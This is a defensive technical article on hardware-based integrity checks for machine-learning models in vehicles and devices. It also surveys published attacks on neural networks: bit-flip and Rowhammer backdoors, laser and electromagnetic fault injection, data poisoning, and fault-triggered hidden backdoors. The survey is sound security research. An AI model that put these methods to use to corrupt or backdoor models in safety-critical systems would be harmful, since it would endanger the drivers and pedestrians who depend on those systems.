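# Hardware security modules for checking the integrity of machine-learning models in safety-critical systems

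## What the design does and the parts it uses

A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate protected processor or chip that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. Banks use HSMs to check card PINs, and carmakers build smaller ones into the chips that run engines, brakes and cameras. An HSM can also help a car, medical device or industrial controller check a machine-learning model before acting on its output. The device computes a short fingerprint of the model, compares it with a signed record of the version the manufacturer approved, and blocks the output if the two differ. Researchers and chip companies have built or described most parts of this design separately, but no published system appears to combine them all.

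The check is needed because a changed neural network still produces answers, at the usual speed and in the usual format, with no error message. A damaged program often crashes, but a neural network is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, and the device multiplies and adds whatever numbers it finds there.

Suppose a camera behind a car's windscreen triggers emergency braking, and its model has 25 million 8-bit weights, stored in a 25 MB file. A 4 KB settings file holds the detection threshold (the score above which a detection counts), the class labels ("pedestrian", "cyclist", "car") and the camera's calibration values. The weights and settings are the run-time parameters, meaning everything besides program code that determines the model's output. The model file has 200 million bits, and if one flips, a weight of 5 (00000101 in binary) can become −123 (10000101). Changing the settings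 takes even less skill. If someone raises the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, the camera discards every pedestrian detection that scores below 0.95.

Some changes of this kind are accidental, caused by a worn memory cell, an interrupted update or a workshop that installs the file for a different camera. Others are made by attackers, who may need to alter very little. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, Luo and Zeng, 2025) describes a way to plant a backdoor in a quantised model, whose weights are small integers like the camera's, by flipping a single bit of one carefully chosen weight. The altered model behaves normally until a trigger pattern appears in the picture, and then gives the answer that the attacker chose. Across three image datasets, the trigger worked 98.9% of the time on average, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by an average of 0.0%. A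 manufacturer who tested the altered model on the usual pictures would probably see nothing wrong. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.6% success and a 0.06% loss of accuracy for full-precision models, on datasets that included traffic signs.

These figures assume that the attacker has flipped the right bit, which is hard to do. The usual technique, Rowhammer, accesses rows of memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that early attacks needed many flips (84 in one case, 12 in another) and assumed that the attacker could flip any bit. In real memory, only some bits are vulnerable, and others often flip along with the target. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, one stray flip in the exponent can change the value by orders of magnitude and break the model, which somebody would notice. The camera's 8-bit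 weights have no exponent, so a stray flip changes a weight by at most half its range, and more of the damage could go unnoticed.

### The basic loop

The camera's defence is a short sequence that runs before its output can reach the brakes:

1. The camera copies the model and the settings file from storage into working memory.
2. It computes a digest, a 32-byte fingerprint, of each.
3. The HSM checks the manufacturer's signature on the reference certificate, which lists the digests of the approved release.
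4. The HSM compares the computed digests with the listed ones.
5. If the signature is valid and both digests match, the camera passes its detections to the brake controller. If anything fails, it passes none and the car falls back to a safer mode.

Let M be the model, P the settings, H the hash function that produces digests, and R the reference certificate with signature s. The camera releases its output only if Verify(public key, R, s) succeeds, H(M) equals the model digest in R, and H(P) equals the settings digest in R. The camera therefore withholds its output even when the model is intact if the threshold in the settings is wrong.

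The camera should hash the copy of the weights that it uses to run the model. *BridgeHammer* (2026) covers chips with a built-in graphics processor, where the main processor loads the weights and the graphics processor later reads them from the same memory. Weights that were correct at loading can be wrong when the graphics processor reads them, and a digest of the file in storage would still match the expected value.

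Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a simpler version of the loop on the QCar, a small research vehicle. At regular intervals, the on-board computer hashed the weights and settings of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, and compared the result with a baseline stored in what they call "a protected location". If the two differed, the car switched to a backup perception module and restored the good files. They tested speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 m/s and intervals of 1, 3 or 5 seconds between checks, triggering five tampering events under each condition. The system detected every one. Ten seconds into another run, they tampered with the software, and the car still halted at a stop sign ten seconds later.

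That is decent evidence for the compare-and-switch part of the loop, but weaker evidence for the rest. Their account includes no signature on the baseline and no HSM. The attacks they describe altered model and configuration files, so the perfect score is little evidence that the loop would catch bits that flip in working memory.

### Digests, signatures and message authentication codes

A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. Tsai and colleagues used SHA-256, one of several such functions that NIST, the US standards agency, specifies in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, carries the result of each block into the next, and produces a digest of 256 bits (32 bytes). The camera's model fills 390,625 blocks, and padding adds one more. Flipping a bit in any block will almost certainly change the digest. According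 to the standard, nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest, so an attacker cannot tune a malicious model until its digest matches the original's.

Computing a digest requires no secret, so an attacker who can replace both the model and the stored digest will pass the comparison. The stored digest therefore needs protection, usually in the form of a signature.

A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a message with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the message and that nobody changed it afterwards. The camera's manufacturer would sign the list of approved digests on its own premises and put only the public key in the car. That key can be public, but NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) requires that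 its integrity be maintained, because someone who replaced it with their own public key could then sign any model they liked. The algorithms in that standard are not expected to withstand a large quantum computer, and a car designed today may still be on the road when such computers exist. In August 2024, the US government approved two signature standards meant to withstand them.

How the model is signed depends on the device. Vakulenko (2020), in *Using PSA Security Toolbox to protect ML on the edge*, a blog post from the chip designer Arm, explains that very small devices often include the model in their firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs the device, so one signature covers both. Larger devices can keep the model as a separate file. If a different company supplies that file and updates it on its own schedule, the device needs an additional, unalterable key in secure storage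 to verify the model. This could easily apply to the brake camera, whose firmware and model may come from different suppliers.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag used to detect changes to data made by anyone without a secret key. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* entry in its security glossary calls it a checksum that uses a symmetric key, so the same key makes and checks the tag. This suits checks within one device. After the camera has verified the manufacturer's signature once, its HSM could tag the approved digests and check the tag later, which usually takes less computation than verifying a signature. However, any device that can check a tag can also make one. If every car shared a MAC key, a thief who extracted it from one camera could forge tags for the whole fleet, so each camera should have its own key.

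### Three meanings of "certificate"

A supplier who says that a model "has a certificate" could mean any of three unrelated things.

A public-key certificate binds a key to its owner. A trusted party, the certification authority, signs a record that contains the owner's identity and public key. NIST observes that without this binding, an attacker can simply claim to be someone else and doesn't need to forge a signature. The camera might use a certificate to establish that a key belongs to the company that supplies its model, but the certificate contains nothing about any particular model.

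A reference certificate binds digests to an approved release. For the camera, it is a signed statement that lists the digests of the 25 MB model and the 4 KB settings file, the version, and the cars that may use both files. The HSM consults this certificate in the basic loop.

A mathematical certificate proves a property of a model's behaviour. It might prove, for one picture of a pedestrian, that no change in brightness up to a stated limit will make the model miss the person. The proof is valid without a key or signature, but it holds only for the exact weights used in it, so one flipped bit can void it. The camera can use a digest of those weights to check that it has loaded the same model.

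### The protected hardware

All of these checks start from a trust anchor, the hardware and first code that must be correct for any later check to be reliable. In the camera, this could be start-up code in read-only memory and the manufacturer's public key, or a digest of that key, stored in fuses that the factory can burn only once. If a flaw in the start-up code lets an attacker skip the signature check, a strong hash function later in the process will not help.

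NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* entry describes an HSM as a physical device that safeguards and manages keys and carries out cryptographic processing. The design uses HSMs at the manufacturer and in the vehicle. The manufacturer's HSM is a plug-in card or a separate box that holds the private key for signing releases. The vehicle's HSM is usually a block inside the main chip, where it can hold the camera's MAC key and protect the reference from changes. Types of protected hardware differ a good deal in what they can store and withstand.

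If the main processor computes the digests, an HSM alone cannot confirm that they came from the model that is running. Malicious software on the main processor could hash a clean copy of the model, submit that digest and run an altered copy. The HSM would find a match, and the brakes would act on the altered model's output.

One remedy is to move the camera's hashing code into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the main processor whose code and data the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. Malicious software in the operating system then could not rewrite the hashing code, but the code would still have to read the memory that the model runs from. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes the same arrangement for data centres, with the check running in an isolated virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX hardware.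 A car chip has far less memory and computing power than a server, so the idea applies to cars more readily than speeds measured on servers do.

Attestation gives another computer the outcome in a signed report from the trust anchor about which software and data a device has loaded. The brake controller could send the camera a fresh random number and receive a signed reply containing that number and the current model digest. The random number stops malicious software from replaying an earlier reply. The brake controller still needs the expected digest for comparison, and the reply shows only what the camera measured, so the hashing needs the same protection as before.

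### Time limits and safe states

How soon a check finds a fault matters for safety. The fault-tolerant time interval is the time a system can run with a fault before a hazardous event may occur. Within that interval, the system must detect the change to the camera's model and move the car to a safer mode. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second, so the interval is probably short.

Tsai and colleagues report that their vehicle detected one malicious update within 0.030 seconds and restored the trusted files in another 0.002, but these figures come from a single timeline. The shortest interval between checks in their tests was one second. At that interval, a change made just after a check would go unnoticed for nearly a second, so an engineer would have to plan for that delay rather than for 0.030 seconds.

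A safe state is an operating mode, such as a controlled stop or a simpler function, in which the risk is acceptable. For the brake camera, it could mean that automatic braking switches off, a warning light comes on and the driver continues without it. Braking hard whenever a digest fails to match would be a poor choice on a motorway. A driverless car has no driver to warn, so it may need a second, simpler perception system that can take over. The QCar had something close to this.

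### An unchanged model can still be a bad one

The integrity check shows that the model in the car is the one the manufacturer signed, but not that the manufacturer was right to sign it. NIST describes digests as a means of detecting changes made since the digest was generated, so the check can't detect flaws the model already had. If someone had slipped poisoned pictures into the training data, the camera would load the backdoored model, find that its digest matched and let its output through to the brakes. The camera would also accept a model nobody tampered with that had never learned to recognise a child in heavy rain.

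The check also does not cover the camera's input. In a separate experiment, Tsai and colleagues blinded the QCar's depth camera with a laser. The attack did not change any files, so comparing digests could not have caught it, and the researchers instead trained classifiers to recognise abnormal behaviour in the vehicle's data. The best classifier, a random forest, found 89.4% of the attack samples, and about one in five of its alarms was false. Detecting file changes is a much easier task, and comparing digests caught every change in their tests.

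## Deciding what to protect and against which attacks

Before choosing an HSM or writing any checking code, the engineers who build the brake camera need to list everything that could change the camera's output if altered. The list obviously includes the 25 million weights, but altering much smaller items can do as much damage.

### What the camera has to protect

- Weights: these determine what the model recognises. A well-chosen change can make it miss every pedestrian, or only pedestrians near a trigger pattern.
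- Scales: these convert stored integers into the values that the model computes with. A weight stored as 5 with a scale of 0.01 counts as 0.05. If someone changes the scale to 0.1, every weight that uses it becomes ten times too large, although the stored weights have not changed.
- Biases: these are constants that each layer of the network adds to its sums. They take up little space and are unusually fragile.
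- Detection threshold: this determines which detections reach the brake controller.
- Label map: this turns class numbers into names. If someone swaps "pedestrian" and "car", a controller that treats the two differently will apply the wrong rules to both.
- Calibration values: on a flat road, a camera can estimate distance from its own height and the point where a pedestrian's feet meet the ground. If someone doubles the stored height, a person 20 metres away appears to be 40 metres away.
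- Inference code: this carries out the multiplications and additions, and can produce wrong answers from perfect weights.
- Monitor settings: these determine when the camera raises an alarm and how often it repeats its checks. Changing the interval from one second to one hour would leave most journeys without a second check.
- Reference certificate: anyone who can get the camera to accept a false one can approve any model.

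A changed threshold in the settings file can matter as much as a changed weight in the model. Hashing the 4 KB file takes little computation, since SHA-256 processes it in about 64 blocks, compared with 390,625 for the model.

The inference code is easy to overlook because it often comes from a shared library. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) tested OpenBLAS, a library many programs use for matrix arithmetic. They reversed its conditional jumps (instructions that choose between two paths) one at a time while it ran an image classifier. Of the 154,554 reversals, 85 lowered the classifier's accuracy, 148 caused a crash or a timeout, and the rest made no difference. Random damage to the code would therefore probably have no effect, but an attacker who knows which 85 jumps to reverse can make the classifier less accurate without changing its weights. The camera needs a digest of the inference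 code and its libraries as well as of the model.

### How an attacker could reach it

In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) argue that a reasonable attacker will choose the attack that works with the fewest resources. Attacks that require physical presence take more resources, especially at scale. An attacker could disable the camera in one car by putting tape over the lens, but disabling the cameras in 100,000 cars requires a route such as the update channel, so that channel deserves attention first.

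A model may pass through a training company, the camera supplier and the manufacturer's update server before it reaches the car. A signature on the finished model can't reveal changes made before signing. Berghoff and colleagues recommend hashing and signing the training data, pre-trained models and intermediate results too, and running background checks on staff who work on sensitive systems.

Once the model is in the car, someone with a workshop tool or access to the memory chip could rewrite the stored files. A digest check at start-up detects such changes.

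The weights then stay in working memory for as long as the car runs. They may sit in separate memory chips (DRAM), memory inside the processor chip (SRAM) or the processor's cache (*BARE-AI*, 2026). An attacker might flip bits there with Rowhammer, voltage or clock disturbances, electromagnetic pulses or lasers. Many systems add error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the memory controller repair a single flipped bit. According to *BARE-AI*, clusters and bursts of flips can get past simple ECC.

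Some components, such as graphics processors and network chips, use direct memory access, which means they read and write memory without going through the main processor. A hardware filter called an IOMMU limits which addresses each component can reach, but it doesn't stop every attack. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) took full control of a computer by flipping bits in its graphics card's memory. One version of their attack needed the IOMMU to be off, but another worked with it on.

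The cables and buses between components are also exposed. An attacker on the link between the camera and the brakes could replace "pedestrian, 20 metres" with "no detections" without changing the model. A message authentication code (MAC) on each message would reveal the substitution.

Engineers use debug ports to read and write a chip's memory during development. If the port still works in a finished car, someone with a cable can change the model's weights after the start-up check. The manufacturer can close the port permanently by burning a fuse, or lock it with a key so that technicians can still examine faulty cameras. Anyone who steals the key can also open the port.

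Old releases are a problem because their signatures remain valid. If version 1.3 of a camera's model misses cyclists at night and version 1.4 fixes the fault, an attacker can reinstall 1.3 unless protected hardware records the lowest version the camera may accept.

Finally, an attacker could attack the check itself. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) describes several experiments in which briefly disturbing a chip's clock made it skip a branch instruction. In two of them, the skipped branch made the network put every input in the same class. A digest comparison usually ends in a similar branch ("if the digests differ, stop"), so a well-timed disturbance might skip that too. Moving the comparison into an HSM or TEE makes this harder, although researchers have also used fault attacks against TEEs.

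| Attack surface | Measure meant to close it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and update channel | Signature on each release; signed training records | Faults and backdoors present before signing |
| Stored files | Digests of the model, settings and code at start-up | Errors that arise as the chip reads a correct file |
| Working memory | ECC; repeated digests | Flips between checks; several flips in one block |
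| Direct memory access | IOMMU | Wrong settings; attacks that get around the filter |
| Buses | MAC on each message | False data from a component that holds the key |
| Debug ports | Fuse or secret key | Theft of the key; physical faults |
| Old signed versions | Lowest accepted version in protected hardware | Flawed releases that the manufacturer has not withdrawn |
| Checking code | Secure boot; HSM or TEE | Disturbances that skip the comparison; programming errors |
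| Reference certificate | Signature; protected public key | Theft of the signing key |

### Why a few flipped bits can ruin a network

A network with millions of weights can usually stay accurate when a few of them are wrong. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) flipped up to 64 random bits in each of six convolutional networks, a type often used for image recognition. The median accuracy hardly changed in five of the six.

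The danger comes from a few bits that greatly change the size of a value. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the number by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 1, so they have a 0 in that position. When the layer adds up its products, the one with the altered weight can dominate the sum, and the error spreads through later layers to the output.

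The camera's 8-bit weights have no exponent, but its biases are probably 32-bit integers. Quantised models generally keep biases at higher precision to preserve accuracy. Flipping bit k of a bias changes its real value by

change = ± s × 2^k,

where s is the scale. Suppose one output of a layer is the sum of 576 products, from a 3 × 3 window over 64 channels. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 128 × 128 = 16,384, so the sum cannot exceed about 9.4 million. Flipping bit 30 of the bias changes the total by 1.07 billion, over 100 times as much. The layer then clips the result to the 8-bit range, and that channel stays at its upper or lower limit for every picture.

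Abumandour and colleagues measured the difference in ResNet18, a common image classifier. A single random bit flip among the high-precision values typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a flip among the quantised weights typically had no effect on accuracy. Random flips rarely hit the biases because there are so few of them. If the camera's model had 25,000 biases, they would occupy 100 KB, compared with 25 MB for the weights. A check that covered only the weights would miss the most fragile part of the model.

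### From simulations to real memory

In 2019, Hong and colleagues simulated one of the first attacks of this kind, on 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), which reviews earlier results, reports that flipping one specific bit could reduce accuracy by over 90%. Quantisation looked like a defence at first, because when Hong and colleagues converted one of their models to 8 bits, they found no parameters that were as sensitive.

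Later in 2019, Rakin, He and Fan published a method that searches a quantised model for the most damaging bits. In simulation, attacks of this type could reduce 8-, 6- or 4-bit classifiers to nearly 0% accuracy with about 13 bit flips. In 2020 DeepHammer, by Yao, Rakin and Fan, combined the same kind of search with Rowhammer on real memory. The attacker had to know the weights, have some test data and flip the exact bits the search had chosen. Some later attacks needed fewer flips, and *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) cites one that needed to flip only one critical bit on average.

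Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6 memory. Graphics memory had seemed safer, partly because it responds more slowly and refreshes its cells more often. The researchers found eight vulnerable bits in the four memory banks they tested. Flipping one of them reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18, from 80.26% to 0.08%, slightly below the 0.1% expected from random guessing among the test's 1,000 classes.

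That figure is the worst result from 50 attempts, which took about half an hour. The vulnerable bit has to line up with the top exponent bit of a weight. When the team used two other bits that fell in the fraction, accuracy barely changed. They also needed to run their own program on the same card as the victim, with ECC off. They saw no bit flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080. Turning ECC on would have stopped the attack, but it takes up about 6.5% of the card's memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

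A year later, the GPUThor attack made ECC look less reliable. It produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the same type of card, where GPUHammer had produced 16. The card's ECC can repair one flip in a 16-byte block and detect two, but with three it may make a wrong repair. Across four types of card with ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips. With ECC on, they triggered about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, each of which crashed the card. They also found a delay of about 10 milliseconds between detection and shutdown, during which a program could still use the corrupted data. In a car with similar hardware, a wrong result computed in that time could reach the brakes. They found no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on cards with HBM or GDDR6X memory.

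These are workstation cards. In a car, a camera may run only the manufacturer's software, so an attacker would have to break in some other way before running a hammering program. A central car computer that also runs downloaded apps is more exposed. The memory in a car is not necessarily more resistant to hammering. Earlier tests that Lin and colleagues cite produced flips after about 4,800 row accesses in LPDDR4, the low-power memory used in many embedded devices, compared with 10,000 in DDR4.

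Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent bit-flip attacks. CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, requires knowledge of the model's structure but none of its weights or data. It targets the small high-precision values and accepts a flip in any of their bits. In their model of very resistant memory, with one gigabyte searched for weak cells, an attacker who needs one exact bit succeeds 0.26% of the time, while an attacker who will accept any bias bit flips at least one 94.8% to 100% of the time.

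CoarseHammer also worked on a real desktop computer with current software and Rowhammer protection built into the memory. The attacking program had no special privileges and never opened the model file. One target was a MobileNetV1 model trained to tell whether a picture contains a person. About four bit flips lowered its median accuracy from 85.4% to 52.8%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. This is probably the closest published result to the brake camera, although the model has only 211,000 parameters and does not have to locate anyone.

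| Source | Model and number format | Memory | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Weight of a Bit*, on early work | Classifiers, 32-bit floating point | Simulated | 1 | Varied | Loss of over 90% |
| *The Weight of a Bit*, on early work | Classifiers, 8-, 6- and 4-bit integers | Simulated | About 13 | Varied | About 0% |
| Lin and colleagues, GPUHammer | ResNet50, 16-bit floating point | GDDR6, ECC off | 1 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
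| Lin and colleagues, GPUHammer | InceptionV3, 16-bit floating point | GDDR6, ECC off | 1 | 69.92% | 0.04% |
| Abumandour and colleagues | ResNet50, 8-bit weights | Desktop DRAM | About 10 | 96.1% | 21.6% |
| Abumandour and colleagues | MobileNetV1, 8-bit weights | Desktop DRAM | About 4 | 85.4% | 52.8% |
| Abumandour and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit weights | Desktop DRAM | About 66 | 62.2% | 25.0% |

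The two ResNet50 results come from different tests, one with 1,000 classes and one with ten, so the remaining 21.6% is less impressive than it looks. The language model Llama-3.2-3B scored 25% on a four-choice exam, the same as guessing.

CoarseHammer works only if the biases are in memory that the attacker can hammer. The camera's biases take up only 100 KB, so they might fit inside the processor chip. This would protect them from Rowhammer, though a laser could still disturb them.

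### Flash memory and physical faults

Small industrial controllers and medical devices often keep the model in flash memory inside a microcontroller and have no separate memory chips to target with Rowhammer. Attacks on these devices generally need physical access.

*An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes tests on a 32-bit microcontroller with 128 KB of flash. By moving a laser spot along the chip, the researchers could choose which bit of a word turned to 1 as the processor read it. The fault lasted only for that read, and the stored bit stayed correct. The digest will therefore still match if the laser fires only while the device runs the model. The attack takes considerable effort because the attacker has to open the chip's packaging and use laboratory equipment.

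Electromagnetic pulses need less preparation. *The Weight of a Bit* cites an experiment in which pulses corrupted 8-bit weights as they were loaded from FRAM, a type of non-volatile memory. Lightweight classifiers lost up to 40% of their accuracy, while larger ones lost less because they had more redundancy. Number format matters here too. Breier and colleagues compared four formats under electromagnetic pulses, and Hommes and colleagues report that 8-bit integers withstood a single fault better than floating-point numbers did.

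### What no integrity check can see

Some attacks succeed while every protected file remains exactly as the manufacturer approved it.

An adversarial input is a picture altered slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. There are 2^1204224 possible colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels with 8 bits per colour value. Training covers a tiny fraction of them, and an attacker can efficiently search the rest for ones the model gets wrong. An attacker without access to the model can train a substitute on similar data and find pictures that fool it, which often fool the original too. Attacks with real objects are harder because the viewing angle, dirt and lighting keep changing, but Berghoff and colleagues cite several that worked.

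In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data. Ordinary testing should reveal an attack meant to make the model worse in general. A backdoor is much harder to find because the model behaves normally on the test images. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign model that classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a 100 km/h speed limit. Nobody can find such a rule just by reading through millions of weights.

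Hommes and colleagues built a backdoor with no visible trigger. They trained it to respond to a particular error inside the network, then caused that error with an electromagnetic pulse or a brief voltage disturbance while a microcontroller ran the model. The input image looked normal, and the weights matched the approved version. The backdoor also evaded representative detection methods. This is a less pressing threat to the brake camera than an altered settings file, because the attacker would need access to both the training process and the device, and the experiments used simple datasets of handwritten digits and small images.

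False sensor data is the remaining case. The laser that blinded the QCar's depth camera changed no files, and a device that fed old video into the cable from the image sensor would not change any either. A MAC could expose the substituted video if the sensor had its own key, but it would not help against the laser, because the sensor would put a valid tag on a useless picture.

### The case for combining measures

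Berghoff and colleagues conclude that no single protective measure is enough. An attacker who learns how a defence works can usually adapt to it, and they found no published defence against adversarial inputs that reliably withstood every attacker who adapted to it. They therefore treat protections inside the model as the last line of defence and surround them with conventional security: signatures along the supply chain, restricted access to training, extra sensors and human supervision where possible. They also advise designers to assume that attackers know which defences a system uses.

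One of the paper's suggestions is to run several models in parallel, and to raise an alarm or switch to a safe state when they disagree. For the brake camera, this might mean adding a second model and comparing both with a radar. Two similar models could fail together, since an adversarial picture that fools one often fools the other. The paper recommends models of different designs, trained on separate data, but its only support for this is the authors' intuition that it would reduce an attacker's chances. A radar seems safer than a second model, because a doctored picture has no effect on it.

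## Choosing the hardware that holds keys and references

Signatures, MACs and version counters protect the brake camera only if the camera can store a few keys and numbers where an attacker can't read or change them. Chipmakers sell several kinds of hardware for this. Some are built into the same chip as the main processor and add little to its cost, while others are separate chips designed to withstand an attacker with laboratory equipment.

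### Security blocks inside the main chip

The smallest option is the Secure Hardware Extension (SHE), a block beside the processor in many vehicle chips. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, publishes the design in its *Specification of Secure Hardware Extensions* (2021), which describes three parts: memory for keys, a circuit for AES encryption, and logic that connects them to the processor. NXP's *Recent Advances in Secure MCU Security Offerings* explains that applications work with references to keys. For example, a program can request a MAC made with key 4 without receiving the key itself.

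Each SHE memory slot holds 16 bytes, plus protection flags and a counter that prevents old key updates from being replayed. A chip has between three and ten slots for general use, or 160 bytes at most. A 32-byte digest doesn't fit in one slot, and splitting it across two wouldn't help, because software can't read the slots back to compare the digest. SHE also supports only AES with 128-bit keys and has no public-key cryptography, so it can't verify the manufacturer's signature on a reference certificate.

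The camera could still use SHE. The main processor would verify the signature once, when it installs a release, and SHE would compute a MAC over the approved digests. The digests and their MAC could then stay in ordinary flash memory, and SHE would check the MAC at every start. But malicious software on the main processor could skip the signature check and have SHE compute a MAC over arbitrary digests.

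A safer version would use SHE's start-up key, which can verify MACs but doesn't make them for other software. The manufacturer would compute the MAC for each car, so it would have to guard the secret keys for the whole fleet. To retire an old release, it could send each car a new key so that the old MAC no longer matches. AUTOSAR requires every key slot to survive at least 100 writes, which is probably enough for all the model updates in a car's lifetime.

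Two of the protection flags suit the camera well. One disables a key when the start-up check fails, and the other disables it while a debugger is attached. However, AUTOSAR does not require SHE to withstand physical attacks such as opening the chip's casing, analysing its power consumption or glitching (briefly disturbing its power supply or clock), although makers may defend against them.

A European research project, EVITA, specified larger blocks and called them HSMs. According to the project's summary, EVITA (2013), the HSM sits on the same chip as the controller it protects and keeps keys and certificates in its own non-volatile memory, which retains data without power. It comes in three classes, and Apvrille, El Khayari and colleagues (2010), in *Secure Automotive On-Board Electronics Network Architecture*, explain what each was for:

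- Full: this protects radio links with other cars and with roadside equipment. It has a fast circuit for public-key signatures, and the designers wanted it to remain secure for at least 20 years.
- Medium: this protects messages between controllers inside the car. Its processor is slower (25 MHz instead of 100 MHz in their example) and it has no public-key circuit, but it can carry out public-key operations in software when time allows.
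- Light: this protects messages to and from sensors and actuators. It needs only a circuit for symmetric cryptography such as AES, and its own memory is optional.

For the full and medium classes, Apvrille and colleagues suggest 512 KB of non-volatile memory, 64 KB of working memory and sixteen 64-bit counters that can only increase. These are estimates from 2010, and real chips vary.

One of their examples, "Active Brake", is similar to the brake camera case. A car receives a warning by radio, its communication unit checks the warning, and the controllers that act on it check that it came from that unit. The controllers have medium or light HSMs, and the sensors have light ones because nothing larger is feasible there. The camera is also a sensor, but it has the harder task of verifying a signature on its reference certificate. With a light HSM, the main processor would have to verify the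 signature, so medium is the lowest class that can do the whole check inside the HSM.

Chips with such HSMs are on sale. Distributor Mouser's *Infineon Technologies AURIX™ TC3xx Microcontrollers* lists a full EVITA HSM for a family of chips used in braking, steering and radar. The HSM has its own 32-bit processor and, according to Infineon's *AURIX™ Security Solutions*, separate circuits for AES, elliptic-curve signatures and SHA-256.

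NXP's *S32K3XX Security Overview and Bring Up* (2021) shows what an HSM adds over SHE. The older S32K1 chips have a SHE-type block with at most 20 AES keys and no listed resistance to physical attacks. The HSM in the newer S32K3 can hold over 100 keys, verify RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, and compute SHA-256. Its listed protections include side-channel resistance and environment monitoring.

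The S32K3's HSM can also read the main processor's flash memory itself. According to NXP's *S32K3xx Secure Boot* (2026), the designer defines up to eight regions by address and length and gives each one a MAC or signature. The 2021 presentation gave a limit of 32, so a designer should count on only eight. The HSM checks the regions after a reset and can check them again while the application runs. Because the HSM reads the memory directly, malicious software can't submit the digest of a clean copy. The HSM can check only memory it can reach, which may exclude a model that runs from a separate memory chip.

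NXP's design can also make a key depend on these checks. A designer can specify, for example, that a key works only if regions 2 and 5 have passed. If the camera used such a key for its messages to the brakes, it could not produce a valid message after a change to the settings file.

### Separate security chips

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component that most people own without knowing it, because PC makers have fitted them for years. It is usually a separate chip. Its most useful feature for checking a model is a set of registers that software can't overwrite. Software can only extend a register with a new digest d, and the TPM then computes

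new value = H(old value ‖ d),

where ‖ means joining the two values end to end. Suppose the camera's start-up code extends a register with the digest of the inference code, then the model, then the settings. The final value depends on all three digests and on their order, and nobody can feasibly find another sequence that produces it. The TPM can sign this value as an attestation, or release a key only when the register holds the expected value.

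A TPM typically has a few kilobytes of non-volatile storage, which is plenty for digests and counters, but it is poorly suited to hashing a model because data reaches it slowly. The camera's 25 MB model would take 10 seconds to arrive over a serial link that carries 20 million bits per second. The main processor therefore computes the digests and sends only those, and the TPM cannot verify that they are correct. Someone with probes on the circuit board can also read or alter unprotected messages between the two chips.

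According to Arm, EVITA built on the TPM specification when it defined its HSMs. Moving the security block into the main chip removes the exposed link between the two and lets the block share the chip's fast access to memory. But the block then also shares the chip's power supply and clock, which an attacker can disturb.

A secure element is a small, hardened chip of the kind found in bank cards and passports. Makers add metal shields, sensors for abnormal voltage or light, and circuits designed to leak as little as possible about their keys. Storage ranges from about one kilobyte to a few tens of kilobytes. Secure elements offer the best physical protection of these options, but they are slow, and each one adds a part to buy, fit and wire up. The camera could use one to guard a valuable private key, but it would add little for checking signatures, because that requires no secret key.

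### TrustZone

Arm's TrustZone splits one processor into a normal side and a secure side, so a designer can build a trusted execution environment (TEE) without adding another processor.

On the larger chips that run Linux or Android, each memory access carries a marker showing whether it came from the secure or the normal side, and the hardware blocks normal software from reaching secure memory. A small program called the monitor switches between the two sides. Microcontrollers have a lighter version, in which the memory address determines which side code belongs to, and normal code can enter the secure side only at approved points. Switching on these chips takes a few clock cycles, which matters in a controller that must react within microseconds.

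TrustZone's advantage for the camera is space, because its secure side can use the device's ordinary memory. A designer could put all 25 MB of weights there, out of reach of a compromised operating system. Whether to run the model there too is part of the question of how to tie outputs to the checked model. TrustZone has two limits for storing keys. It has no permanent storage of its own, so the keys must come from fuses or another security block. It also doesn't normally encrypt memory outside the chip, so an attacker who can probe the memory's wiring may be able to read or change the secure side's data.

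Chip designers can combine TrustZone with dedicated key storage. Arm's Runtime Security Engine, a separate security processor, has 2 to 32 hardware slots of 32 bytes each, according to *RSE key management*, documentation from Trusted Firmware-M, an open-source secure firmware project for Arm chips. The largest version therefore holds only 1 KB.

### Keys from variations in the chip

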